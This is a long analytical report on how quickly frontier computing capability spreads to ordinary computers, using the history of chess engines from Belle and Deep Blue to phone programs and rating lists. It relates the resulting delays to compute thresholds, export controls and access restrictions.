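# How long frontier AI capability takes to reach ordinary computers: the evidence from chess engines

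## What is being measured, and why chess

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves, usually by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. Programmers have written engines since the 1950s, for mainframes, purpose-built chess machines, home computers and phones, and testers have rated many of them on the same kind of scale that human players use. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but programs on ordinary phones now play better than any human. The time between those two achievements is one example of what this report measures, which is how long it takes before an ordinary computer can do something that the best machine in the world can already do.

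How well restrictions on chips or AI models work depends on how long frontier capabilities take to reach ordinary computers. If a dangerous capability needs a large data centre when it first appears, a government that controls large data centres can control the capability until cheaper machines can run it. A delay of fifteen years would leave time to build defences, while a delay of one year would make the control more like an early warning.

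*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a given level of AI performance becomes cheaper to reach. Chips deliver more computation per dollar (for AI chips, the figure doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021), and better algorithms need less computation for the same result (for one standard image-recognition task, half as much every nine months between 2012 and 2022). These gains multiply. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of these improvements. Through the access effect, more people can afford a given level of performance each year. Through the performance effect, the biggest spenders can reach higher levels than before. The frontier, meaning the best performance available anywhere whatever the hardware costs,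 therefore keeps advancing while earlier levels of performance become available to more people.

Three policy tools depend on how long frontier AI capability takes to reach ordinary computers. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or policy applies to a model. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26 operations. Export controls block the sale of certain chips to certain buyers, as US rules have done for AI chips and Chinese organisations since October 2022. Access restrictions apply to the model itself, for instance by keeping it on its developer's servers and limiting who may use it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that governments regulate hardware partly because chips, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, are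 hard to copy. Regulators can also detect a large cluster by its size and power use, exclude a buyer from the market and count the operations a chip performs. In addition, a small number of firms dominate key steps of chip production. The paper also lists algorithmic and hardware progress among the weaknesses of regulating hardware, and an estimate of the delay helps quantify that weakness.

### How an engine chooses a move

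Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes three main parts of a chess engine: a representation of the board that generates the legal moves, an evaluation function that turns a position into a number, and a search. In a classical engine, the evaluation is mostly a tally. A pawn counts for 100, a knight or bishop for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for things like advanced pawns, mobility and king safety.

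That number is crude, because a position in which White is a queen ahead scores well for White even if Black is about to give checkmate. The engine therefore plays out the legal moves in memory, then the replies, then the replies to those, and evaluates only the positions at the ends of these lines. It works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result.

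The tree is hard to search because it is so large. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, and each extra ply (one move by one side) multiplies the number of lines by about that much. With 35 moves per position, looking ten plies ahead means about 2.8 quadrillion lines.

Alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the answer. Say the engine has examined move A and found it worth 3 against the best reply. The first reply it tries to move B brings the value down to 2. The opponent can hold B to 2 or less, so B cannot beat A, and the engine drops B without looking at the other replies. The savings depend on trying good moves early. In the best case, the number of positions falls to roughly its square root, which cuts the effective number of branches per ply from about 35 to about 6. A table of positions already searched saves further work, because different orders of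 moves often lead to the same position.

Later programmers gave up some certainty for more depth. With late move reductions, an engine uses its previous, shallower search to rank the moves, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. This can reduce the effective branching factor to below 2, according to Regan, but the engine may miss a subtle threat for several rounds of search.

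Faster hardware and better algorithms both make a chess engine stronger, and better algorithms also change how much strength a faster computer adds. Searching ten plies deep means examining about 60 million positions at an effective branching factor of 6, and about a thousand at a factor of 2. A computer that is ten times faster adds roughly 1.3 plies in the first case and 3.3 in the second, though the search in the second case is less thorough because the engine skims many of the branches.

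It is also hard to separate gains from hardware and gains from algorithms. Programmers had discussed storing the board as strings of 64 bits, one bit per square, since the late 1950s. This method became decisively better only with 64-bit processors, on which an engine can update a rook's moves along a rank in two machine cycles. The gain could be credited to the chip or to the program, so any split between the two is partly arbitrary.

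### The Elo scale

Elo ratings turn game results into a measure of strength. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should collect 76 points from 100 games, perhaps with 76 wins and 24 losses, perhaps with 52 wins and 48 draws. A gap of 400 points gives 91%. The table that the international federation uses for human players, in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), follows a slightly different curve but also gives 0.76 for a 200-point gap.

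Only the difference D enters the formula, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. This is why FIDE calls its scale "an arbitrary one". The familiar landmarks are conventions of the human pool: about 2200 for a master, 2500 for a grandmaster, and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen's peak in 2014.

The scale suits this question because exponential growth in computing power shows up on it as something close to a straight line. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times more computing power went with about 242 more Elo points. Programs also got cleverer over those decades, so a comparison across eras could credit some of the cleverness to the chips. But SSDF, a Swedish association of hobbyists that has tested chess computers since 1984, got a similar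 figure by running the same programs at different speeds. Its rule of thumb in 1995 was 70 points per doubling of clock speed, or about 233 points for a factor of ten. (The gain per doubling is smaller for today's much stronger engines.)

### Why ratings from different lists do not line up

A chess engine's rating depends on the machine it runs on, its thinking time, and the opponents it plays. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) lists Arasan 23.4 at 3524 on one desktop processor and at 3439 on an older one.

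The choice of opponents matters because games between computers determine only the differences between their ratings. To place its list on a human scale, SSDF used several hundred games between computers and Swedish tournament players. This put the list on the Swedish scale, and according to SSDF, American ratings were about 150 points higher for the same strength. SSDF also had to correct the list's overall level more than once. John Kominek reproduces a record of these corrections in the forum thread *Real engine ELO*, including a 100-point cut in 2000 because the top computers were rated too high relative to humans.

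Thinking time is another source of mismatch. SSDF gave each side two hours for 40 moves. The volunteers of CCRL, another long-running set of rating lists, use the equivalent of 15 minutes for 40 moves on one reference processor, and adjust the clock on other machines to match. The eightfold difference is three doublings, worth about 200 points by SSDF's rule. Most of this cancels out when every engine on a list gets the same time, but it matters when someone compares an engine with a human who had two hours.

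Ratings also depend on the starting positions and the statistical method. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the engine Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on a list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces, and 3829 on a list with a different set of shuffled positions. In the thread *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Larry Kaufman found that two lists of ordinary chess differed by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of good amateurs, and blamed the software that converts results into ratings. A contributor to another thread, *CCRL scaling versus human player*, cites a 1980s chess computer rated 2075 on one list and about 1575 on CCRL, and adds that the gap narrows at lower ratings. If so, adding or subtracting a fixed number of points will not convert one list's ratings into the other's.

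These discrepancies can shift dates by years. Thompson and colleagues put the average improvement of chess programs at 37.6 points a year, so a 100-point error in the anchor moves a date by more than two and a half years, and a 150-point error moves it by four. Comparisons within one list, or direct games between two programs, are much safer than comparing a human rating from one list with an engine rating from another.

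### Delay, efficiency factor and two uses of compute

Commodity hardware means computers that ordinary buyers own. The delay is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability on a stated class of commodity hardware. It has a separate value for each class:

- The desktop delay ends when an ordinary buyer can get a home computer and a program that together reach the level in question.
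- The phone delay ends when a phone can do the same on its own processor, with no help from a server.
- The graphics-card delay ends when a home computer with a single gaming graphics card can do it. This class matters mainly for neural networks, which run well on such cards. On the Fischer Random list that Banks published, the neural engine Leela Chess Zero has 4080 points on an RTX 5050, a gaming card, and is statistically level with Stockfish 18.

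Any figure for the delay also needs a stated level of play and a stated thinking time. Matching the world champion is a different target from matching Deep Blue, and a phone that needs a day per move has not matched a machine that needed three minutes. In recent years the strongest engines have been free downloads for home computers, so there has been almost no delay to measure. The informative part of the chess record comes from periods when the best play required unusual hardware.

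The efficiency factor is how many times less compute a newer algorithm needs to match an older one at a stated level of performance. The Stockfish developers say that a user who moves from version 14 to version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality, which is an efficiency factor of at least six. If a frontier machine has 1,000 times the computing power of a desktop, chips that are 100 times faster and an efficiency factor of 10 would together close the gap.

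Compute can also be divided by when it is used. Run-time compute is used while playing a game or answering a question, and development compute is used beforehand for training, tuning or testing. Deep Blue's hardware mattered mostly at run time. A modern engine also needs a lot of development compute, some of it from volunteers. The announcement of Stockfish 19, for example, asks users to donate hours or days of processor time. Anyone who downloads the engine benefits from that computation and needs only enough hardware to run it. Policy thresholds for compute count training, while most of the older chess evidence concerns run time, so a delay measured in chess does not translate directly into how long a training threshold will last.

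### Chess as evidence

Few other capabilities have been measured for this long on anything like a single scale. The rules of chess have not changed in any way that matters to an engine, and results are a matter of degree. Claude Shannon, who proposed chess as a test problem for computers in 1950, liked that its solutions have "a continuous range of 'quality'" (quoted in Prost, 2012, *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*). The sample is also large, since SSDF had collected 162,991 games by 435 computers by May 2023.

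Old programs also still run, which is probably the most useful feature of chess for this purpose. SSDF deliberately tests new programs against old ones its members have kept, and it includes retired machines' games in its calculations to keep the list stable. Enthusiasts can now run many 1980s chess computers as software on a modern PC. Chessdom, a chess news site, reported that Stockfish 13, the benchmark engine on one rating list, had dropped to 17th place four years after its release, close to 200 points behind the current version. An experimenter can run either version on old or new hardware and see what changes.

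But chess is one narrow game with complete information and an exact definition of winning, and it may have a ceiling. Regan argues that if a strong engine can draw some fraction of its games against any opponent, no opponent can ever be rated more than a fixed distance above it. Pilz and colleagues expect such ceilings to help followers catch up, since extra computing power eventually improves the leader's performance very little. A ceiling's effect on the delay is less clear. It makes engines near the top harder to tell apart, but the delay is the time an ordinary computer takes to reach a level that some machine has already reached.

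The openness of chess engines is a more serious complication. For much of the period since Deep Blue, anyone could read the code of a leading or near-leading engine, and the announcement of Stockfish 16 described top-engine chess as firmly in the hands of free and open-source teams. A good idea could spread to every desktop within months. AI companies keep many of their methods private, which should make their lead last longer than a chess engine's. But they and their competitors also put far more money and talent into finding better algorithms than chess programmers ever had, which should shorten that lead.

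## Dated matches: from supercomputer to desktop to phone

The most direct way to measure the delay is to take a dated result by an exceptional machine and find the first comparable result by a cheaper one. Three machines with purpose-built chess hardware give useful starting dates: Belle in 1982, Deep Blue in 1997 and Hydra in 2005. These dates are mostly secure, but it is harder to decide which later result is comparable, because the evidence is usually a handful of games against humans of varying strength. A different choice can change the measured delay by several years.

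### Belle and the first home machines at its level

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon developed Belle at Bell Laboratories in the 1970s. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Belle*, their original software searched about 200 positions per second, and the final machine, which had custom circuits for generating moves and scoring positions, searched about 160,000. The machine weighed around 60 kg.

Belle was the first machine to earn a master's rating from the US Chess Federation (USCF). LLNL, the American national laboratory where a programmer of the rival engine Cray Blitz worked, gives the rating as 2250. The date is slightly uncertain. The Computer History Museum's photograph caption *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson at the 13th North American Computer Chess* (1982) gives it as 1982, and Dana Mackenzie, who played Belle in February 1983, describes the rating as recent at the time. Another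 Cray Blitz programmer, in the forum thread *Question about Program called Belle*, remembers Belle receiving its master certificate at the 1983 world computer championship.

Home machines of the time were far weaker. Players Chess News (1986) reported that at the end of 1981 the best models from four manufacturers cost between $350 and $625 and played at nearly a 1600 level. The Elo formula gives a player an expected score of about 2% against an opponent 650 points stronger.

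Fidelity, one of those manufacturers, had a home machine with a master's rating by 1988. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Excel*, the Fidelity Mach III earned 2265 from the USCF's computer rating agency over 48 games against rated players. By that rating, the delay was six years. But the same machine was rated only about 1993 on the SSDF list. Adding SSDF's 150-point allowance for American ratings gives about 2143, roughly 100 points below Belle. At the average pace of improvement that Thompson and colleagues measured, home machines would have needed three more years to close that gap, making the delay nine years.

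Belle and Cray Blitz also show that positions per second can be a poor measure of playing strength. In 1983 Cray Blitz, running on a supercomputer, examined about 20,000 positions per second, an eighth of Belle's speed, but it beat Belle and won the championship. Its programmer says in the same thread that it searched one ply deeper than Belle because Belle's circuits could order moves only in a very simple way, which made Belle's alpha-beta pruning less effective.

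### What Deep Blue's level was

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the machine that beat Kasparov, an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors controlling 480 chess chips that Hsu designed. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so the machine's theoretical maximum was about a billion, but its sustained speed was 200 million. In a typical 12-ply search, software on the processors handled the first eight plies and the chips handled the last four. The software also followed forcing lines to about 40 plies.

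In an early test described by Hsu, a hardware bug slowed a single Deep Blue chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, which was about the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro PC. This implies that the PC searched 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second, so the full Deep Blue machine was roughly 600 to 1,400 times faster.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match at tournament speed that ended on 11 May 1997. IBM then retired it. The 1997 version had played no other public games, and IBM never distributed it, so nobody could test it further.

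Deep Blue therefore has no reliable rating. Its score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a 58-point lead over Kasparov, who was rated about 2815, so Hsu estimates roughly 2875 but warns against taking the figure too seriously. Half a point more or less in the match would have changed the estimate by about 60 points. The statistician Jeff Sonas, quoted in ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), uses a method that gives less weight to short matches and gets 2806. A smaller version, Deep Blue Jr., scored better than three to one against the grandmasters on IBM's team, from which Hsu estimates a rating above 2700.

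Because there are so few games, Regan rates the moves instead. He compares each move with the choices of Rybka 3, a later and very strong engine, and uses thousands of human games to convert the accuracy into a rating. On this measure Deep Blue played at 2850 in 1997, plus or minus 190, and Kasparov at 2585, plus or minus 260. Kasparov's figure is 230 points below his actual rating, though that gap is within the margin of error. If he did play badly, the match result overstates Deep Blue's strength. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also points out that winning the match does not imply that Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. A reasonable estimate of Deep Blue's rating is 2700 to 2900, a range equal to five years of progress at the rates of that period.

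### Desktop programs against the champions

Whether PCs were already close behind Deep Blue in 1997 depends on the time limit. In 1994 the PC program ChessGenius beat Kasparov in a game faster than tournament chess. Hsu reports that Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player, lost 4.5–1.5 to a PC program in blitz and shortened games in the late 1990s, but beat the same program 1.5–0.5 in slower games. Humans benefit more than programs from extra time because they can use it to avoid simple mistakes, so a PC program has to play as well as Deep Blue at tournament speed to count as matching it.

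The matches that come closest to Deep Blue's took place between 2002 and 2006:

- In October 2002, Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000.
- In 2003, Kasparov, no longer champion but still the highest-rated player, drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with X3D Fritz.
- In late 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2.

Regan's move-based ratings for the programs in these four matches range from 2855 to 3055, with error margins of 140 to 275. Within those margins, each rating overlaps with Deep Blue's 2850. The results make it hard to argue that the programs were much weaker than Deep Blue, though they don't show that any was stronger.

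The 2006 match is the only clear win over a reigning champion, but one of Kramnik's two losses came from overlooking mate in one. If he had drawn that game, the score would have been 3.5–2.5, the same as Deep Blue's.

But the desktop programs also faced a harder test. In the ChessBase report on Adams and Hydra, the grandmaster John Nunn notes that Kramnik insisted on receiving a copy of the program several months before the match. Kasparov had no such access to the 1997 Deep Blue, whose team adjusted its evaluation between games. Preparation matters a great deal. In the first Deep Blue match, in 1996, Kasparov was level after four games, then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. In 1984 the International Master David Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0, although Hsu thought the two were about equally strong. A program that only drew with a well-prepared Kramnik may therefore have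 been as good as one that beat an unprepared Kasparov.

These also may not count as results for ordinary computers. "Deep" in a program's name meant a version written for several processors at once, and in 2002 few home computers had more than one. A better example comes from a tournament in Bilbao in 2004. According to Nunn, Fritz, running on a laptop from a local department store, scored 3.5 out of 4 there against Ruslan Ponomariov, Veselin Topalov and Sergey Karjakin (whom it played twice). The opponents were strong, but four games is a small sample.

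### Hydra

Hydra was a later attempt to win with special hardware, paid for by the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi. It was a cluster of 64 computers, according to ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra in London*, and each had a card of reprogrammable chips to speed up the search. Together they examined about 200 million moves per second, close to Deep Blue's speed. (ChessBase's report after the match credits it with 32 processors.)

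ChessBase's *Hydra unbeatable in Abu Dhabi* reports that Hydra beat the commercial program Shredder 5.5–2.5 in August 2004. That score corresponds to a lead of nearly 140 rating points, though an estimate from eight games is uncertain. In June 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world's number seven, 5.5–0.5. A standard calculation gives Hydra a performance rating above 3000 for that match, but Sonas's method, which allows for the small number of games, gives about 2850.

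Even before the Adams match, the advantage of Hydra's special hardware was in doubt. At Bilbao in 2004, Hydra and Fritz, which ran on a laptop, both scored 3.5 out of 4. The chess writer Mig Greengard, also quoted by ChessBase, said that humans using laptops had beaten Hydra in a tournament where players could consult engines.

Ratings are the best guide to when desktop programs overtook Hydra. AI Impacts notes that in 2006 the PC program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the SSDF list, above Kasparov's record of 2851. If Sonas's figure for Hydra is about right, an ordinary computer passed it within about a year. Hydra's and Rybka's ratings come from different pools, so the comparison could easily be wrong by 100 points. No special-purpose chess machine has led since, unless one counts AlphaZero in 2017, which ran on Google's AI chips.

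### Pocket Fritz 4

The best early evidence for phones comes from the Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires, an annual tournament that admitted a computer among its human players. It gave different classes of hardware a broadly similar test:

- In July 2005, Shredder 9 won on a 3.5 GHz Pentium 4 desktop. ChessBase's *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur* (2005) gives its performance rating as 2758, in spite of a game in which it gave away a piece for nothing.
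- In 2007, a handheld version of Fritz came fourth with 5.5 out of 10, according to pedrox (2008), in *Pocket Fritz 3*.
- In 2008, the handheld program had a new engine, HIARCS, and won with 8 out of 10. The opponents' ratings listed in *Pocket Fritz 3 Wins 'Human' Chess Tourney* average 2451, which makes this a performance of about 2690.
- In August 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won nine games and drew one, for 9.5 out of 10. It ran a newer version of HIARCS on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528 MHz processor.

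Two performance ratings are quoted for the 2009 result, 2938 and 2898, because there are two ways to convert the score into a rating. The opponents' ratings listed in HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* average 2427. Under the logistic formula, a 95% score means a lead of 512 points, which gives 2938 or 2939 depending on rounding. FIDE's conversion table allows only 470 points for the same score, which gives about 2897. Neither number is more correct, and at such a high score both change a lot with a single result. Under the logistic formula, one more draw instead of a win would have lowered the rating to about 2809, and ten wins would have given no finite rating.

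The phone must have been much slower than Deep Blue. The Pentium Pro in Hsu's comparison used roughly 500 to 1,300 processor cycles per position. At the same rate, the phone's 528 MHz processor would examine between 400,000 and a million positions per second, or 200 to 500 times fewer than Deep Blue. This estimate is probably too high, because a phone chip of 2009 did less work per cycle than a desktop chip. A widely repeated figure for Pocket Fritz 4 is below 20,000 positions per second, which would make it at least 10,000 times slower than Deep Blue. If the phone played at Deep Blue's level, better search and evaluation must have made up for most of the missing speed.

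The tournament result alone does not establish that it did. The strongest opponent was rated 2522, and the field averaged almost 400 points below Kasparov. A player with a true strength of 2800 should score about 9 points against this field, and one of 2700 about 8.3, so a 2700 player with some luck could have scored 9.5. The reports also come from the program's makers and from ChessBase, which sold it, although HIARCS published all ten games, so anyone can check them.

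Regan's analysis of the moves supports the claim more directly, since it does not depend on the opponents' ratings. It puts Pocket Fritz 4 at 2905, plus or minus 165, and Deep Blue at 2850. Regan cautions that the method measures similarity to Rybka 3, which may favour engines from Rybka's period over a machine from 1997. The method also measures accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems each player sets the other, and weaker opponents set easier problems.

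### The delays

The table dates each delay from Belle's rating in 1982, Deep Blue's win in May 1997 or Hydra's win in June 2005.

| Date | Machine | Hardware and speed | Opponent or test | Result | Delay in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | Custom circuits, 160,000 positions per second | US tournament players | Rating 2250 | Start | LLNL; Chess Programming Wiki |
| 1988 | Fidelity Mach III | Home chess computer, 16 MHz | Rated players, 48 games | Rating 2265 | 6 | Chess Programming Wiki |
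| May 1997 | Deep Blue | 480 chess chips, 200 million positions per second | Kasparov | 3.5–2.5 | Start | Hsu |
| 2000 | Deep Junior | Multiprocessor PC program | Grandmasters at Dortmund | 4.5 out of 9 | 3 | Regan |
| Oct 2002 | Deep Fritz | Multiprocessor PC program | Kramnik | 4–4 | 5.5 | Regan |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Multiprocessor PC program | Kasparov | 3–3 | 6 | Regan |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz | PC program | Kasparov | 2–2 | 6.5 | Regan |
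| 2004 | Fritz | Laptop from a shop | Ponomariov, Topalov, Karjakin | 3.5 out of 4 | 7 | ChessBase |
| July 2005 | Shredder 9 | Desktop, 3.5 GHz | Mercosur Cup | First, performance 2758 | 8 | ChessBase |
| Late 2006 | Deep Fritz | Multiprocessor PC program | Kramnik | 4–2 | 9.5 | Regan |
| Aug 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4 | Phone, 528 MHz | Mercosur Cup | 9.5 out of 10 | 12 | HIARCS |
| June 2005 | Hydra | Cluster with special chips, 200 million moves per second | Adams | 5.5–0.5 | Start | ChessBase; ChessBase |
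| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | Home computer | SSDF list | Rating 2902 | About 1 | AI Impacts |

Eight to nine years is a fair central estimate of how long desktops took to reach Deep Blue's level. The estimate lies between the laptop's result in 2004, which involved few games but clearly ordinary hardware, and the 2006 match, which repeated Deep Blue's feat of beating a reigning champion. Counting a drawn match as enough shortens the delay to five and a half years. Relying on move-based ratings could shorten it to three, because Regan rates Deep Junior's play at Dortmund in 2000 at 2845, practically the same as Deep Blue's. However, that rating has an error margin of 165 points, and the program was built for more than one processor.

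Measuring the delay from a single game can even give a negative number. In 1995, two years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a prototype of it lost to the PC program Fritz, according to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. The prototype was much weaker than the 1997 machine and one game proves very little, but the result shows how much the measured delay can depend on which event is chosen.

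The phone figure looks steadier, mainly because there are fewer events to choose from. The lag is eleven years if measured to the 2008 tournament win and twelve and a half if measured to the release of Pocket Fritz 4, which ChessBase's *Pocket Fritz 4* (2009) dates to 14 December 2009. Requiring a result against elite opposition would make it longer. Games between engines are better evidence here, such as a 2014 match in which Komodo on a phone beat a ten-year-old program running on much faster hardware. Phones took less time to catch up with desktops. In the Mercosur Cup, a handheld computer came close to the desktop's 2005 performance after three years and exceeded it after four.

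These delays include the time other programmers needed to reach Deep Blue's level by their own methods. In 1999 Hsu was starting a company to make a consumer chess chip that might let a desktop machine beat the world champion as early as 2000. Commercial programmers instead reached that level with software for standard processors. Copying Deep Blue's method in software would have taken far longer. Hsu estimates that one position required up to 40,000 ordinary instructions, so searching 200 million positions per second would have needed about 8 trillion instructions per second. A 3.5 GHz Pentium 4 could manage perhaps 10 billion at best, 800 times too few, yet programs on PCs of that generation were already playing at about Deep Blue's level.

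## Rating lists: separating hardware from algorithms by statistics

Part of the PCs' improvement must have come from better programs, but a few matches cannot show how much. Rating lists give a much longer record.

### What the two main lists hold constant

According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, SSDF's members play programs against one another on standard hardware. They replace that hardware from time to time, so the top of the list shows how well a good program plays on a good home computer of the day. The series of yearly leaders in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation, a tabletop chess computer, at 1631. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) has a similar series from 1985 to 2023. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, the neural engine Leela Chess Zero became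 the first program above 3600, with 3610 points after 297 games. The top rating therefore rose 1,979 points in 39 years, or about 51 a year.

SSDF upgraded its hardware in steps. In 2008 it moved from PCs with a 1200 MHz Athlon processor to PCs with four cores at 2.4 GHz (Grace, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, 2013). By 2020 its newest machines had eight cores at 3.6 GHz (*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*).

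CCRL's volunteers try to keep the hardware constant instead. Their early rules, in *CCRL 40/15 Testing Conditions (previously 40/40)*, allowed 40 minutes for 40 moves on a 2.4 GHz Athlon 64. Each tester ran the engine Crafty as a speed test to find the equivalent time on another machine. The reference processor is now an Intel i7-4770K from 2013 and the limit is 15 minutes, so the shorter time offsets much of the extra speed. CCRL also has a Blitz list, with two minutes per side plus a second for each move. CCRL (2026) calculated the May 2026 edition from 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs, and Stockfish 17.1 led it with 3792 points.

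Comparing the SSDF and CCRL lists does not give a sensible estimate of hardware's contribution. In principle, SSDF's list reflects hardware and software progress together and CCRL's reflects software progress alone, so subtracting CCRL's gains from SSDF's should leave the gains due to hardware. Banks's *Progress over the last 18 years* puts the latest single-processor Stockfish 950 points above an engine from 18 years earlier, a gain of 53 points a year without faster hardware. SSDF's leader rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3610 in 2023, a gain of 42 points a year on hardware that became much faster. The subtraction therefore implies that faster hardware lowered ratings by about 11 points a year.

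Part of the explanation is that Banks started from an engine rated 2690, while the best program of 2006 was rated 2892 on CCRL's list. Starting from 2892 lowers the pace to about 42 points a year, but that still leaves no gain to attribute to hardware, so points on the two lists are evidently not equivalent.

SSDF's series is also hard to interpret on its own. Its top rating jumped at the end of 2008, when the members introduced four-core machines, but Grace points out that a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list at the same time. Ratings also jumped on CCRL and a similar list, CEGT, neither of which had changed its hardware. The new machines and the new program probably both contributed to SSDF's jump, but the top rating alone cannot show how much each did.

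### Subtracting the hardware

The usual way round this is to estimate what faster hardware contributed and credit the remainder to software:

software gain = total gain − (hardware doublings × Elo per doubling)

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes this as Grace's approach to chess. The Elo gained per doubling comes from published tests, and the number of doublings usually comes from Moore's law, the observation that the transistor count of a chip doubles about every two years.

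A participant in the forum thread *Hardware vs Software* did a similar calculation for the engine Fritz. On the same modern computer, the 2009 version was about 375 points stronger than the 1999 version. If computers became 32 times faster over the decade, their speed doubled five times. At 75 points per doubling, faster hardware would also have added 375 points, the same as software. But the participant had earlier suggested that hardware became 200 times faster, which would be worth about 573 points and would reduce software's share of the total gain to 40%.

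Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, avoided some of this guesswork in 2010 by measuring the contributions of both hardware and software for that one program. *Final results*, a forum post by bob, reports the measurements. To measure the software's contribution, Hyatt ran the 1995 version and the then-current one on the same hardware, against the same opponents and from the same starting positions. After two runs of 30,000 games for each version, the newer one was about 360 rating points ahead.

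For hardware, Hyatt first calculated the increase in speed. Crafty examined 20,000 positions per second on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1995 and 30 million on a six-core processor in 2010. The six cores duplicate some of each other's work, so Hyatt counted them as 4.5. That leaves 22.5 million useful positions per second, about 1,100 times the 1995 speed. Hyatt rounded this to 1,024, or ten doublings.

Hyatt then gave the 1995 version half its normal thinking time, which lowered its rating by 76 points, and a quarter of its normal time, which lowered it by another 88. Hardware became a thousand times faster over the 15 years, or ten doublings, which at about 80 points per doubling accounts for 800 of the 1,160 points gained. Software's share is therefore 360 points, or 31%. That is equivalent to four and a half doublings of hardware speed, or a factor of about 23.

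Other participants found weaknesses in this. One asked how the 1995 version could have beaten grandmasters if it was 1,100 points weaker than the current one. Hyatt replied that those wins came in blitz, but agreed that the full range was probably too wide. He expected both parts to shrink and their ratio to stay about the same.

Another participant pointed out that one program's progress can differ from progress at the frontier. Crafty had been near the top in 1995 but had since fallen behind. Hyatt accepted that it trailed the leading program, Rybka, by about 300 points on the rating lists, though perhaps by only 200 without the effect of prepared openings. Adding this gap to the software gain raises software's share to 41–45%. This range seems better for estimating the delay, because someone who wants frontier performance on a home computer will use the best program available.

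The split between hardware and software also depends on which is changed first. Hyatt compared the two versions on modern hardware. In *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, he suspected that the old version would be less far behind if both ran on a 1995 Pentium, in which case software's measured contribution would be smaller on old machines. For the same problem in image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, average each factor's contribution over every possible order. Doing this for Crafty would require the missing test on the old Pentium.

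### Estimates from longer records

Grace looked at progress in six areas: solving logic puzzles, playing games, factoring large numbers, simulating physics, optimising schedules and similar plans, and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. Grace warns that such estimates are probably optimistic, because researchers tend to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

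Grace found that chess engines gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and judged the very noisy evidence to be consistent with hardware supplying half of that gain, or 25 points a year. If computers doubled in speed every two years, each doubling was worth 50 points, well below Hyatt's 80.

In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of Belle against each other and found that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that an extra ply needed a sixfold increase in speed. Combining the two figures gives about 77 points per doubling of speed.

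Levy and Newborn also found that the best programs had gained about 200 points for each extra ply between 1978 and 1989, and took this as support for Thompson's figure. Grace objects that this interpretation leaves almost no room for gains from better software in those years, which is hard to believe. If programmers were also improving their evaluation functions, part of the 200 points came from those improvements. Any estimate of hardware's contribution based on historical progress has the same problem.

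It is a serious problem for the regression in which Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Variation in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, and they attribute the remaining 12% to factors such as better algorithms. That split makes software look far less important than it does in Hyatt's or Grace's work.

But algorithms improved alongside computing power, so the regression's estimate of the hardware effect includes some of the gains from algorithms. In the same data, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and computing power by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. Dividing one trend by the other gives about 269 points for each tenfold increase, close to the reported 242. If algorithms had supplied half of the progress, a tenfold increase in computing power would have added only about 134 points, but the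 regression would still have produced a figure near 269. The 12% is better read as the part of the ratings that does not follow the trend in computing power, rather than as software's share.

The paper's measure of computing power also favours hardware. It counts the positions a program examines, so when a programmer makes the same computer search twice as many, the gain counts as extra computing power. A separate estimate, which the paper quotes from the Deep Blue team, gives 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed. At that rate, computing power accounts for about 28 of the 37.6 points a year, leaving about a quarter for everything else.

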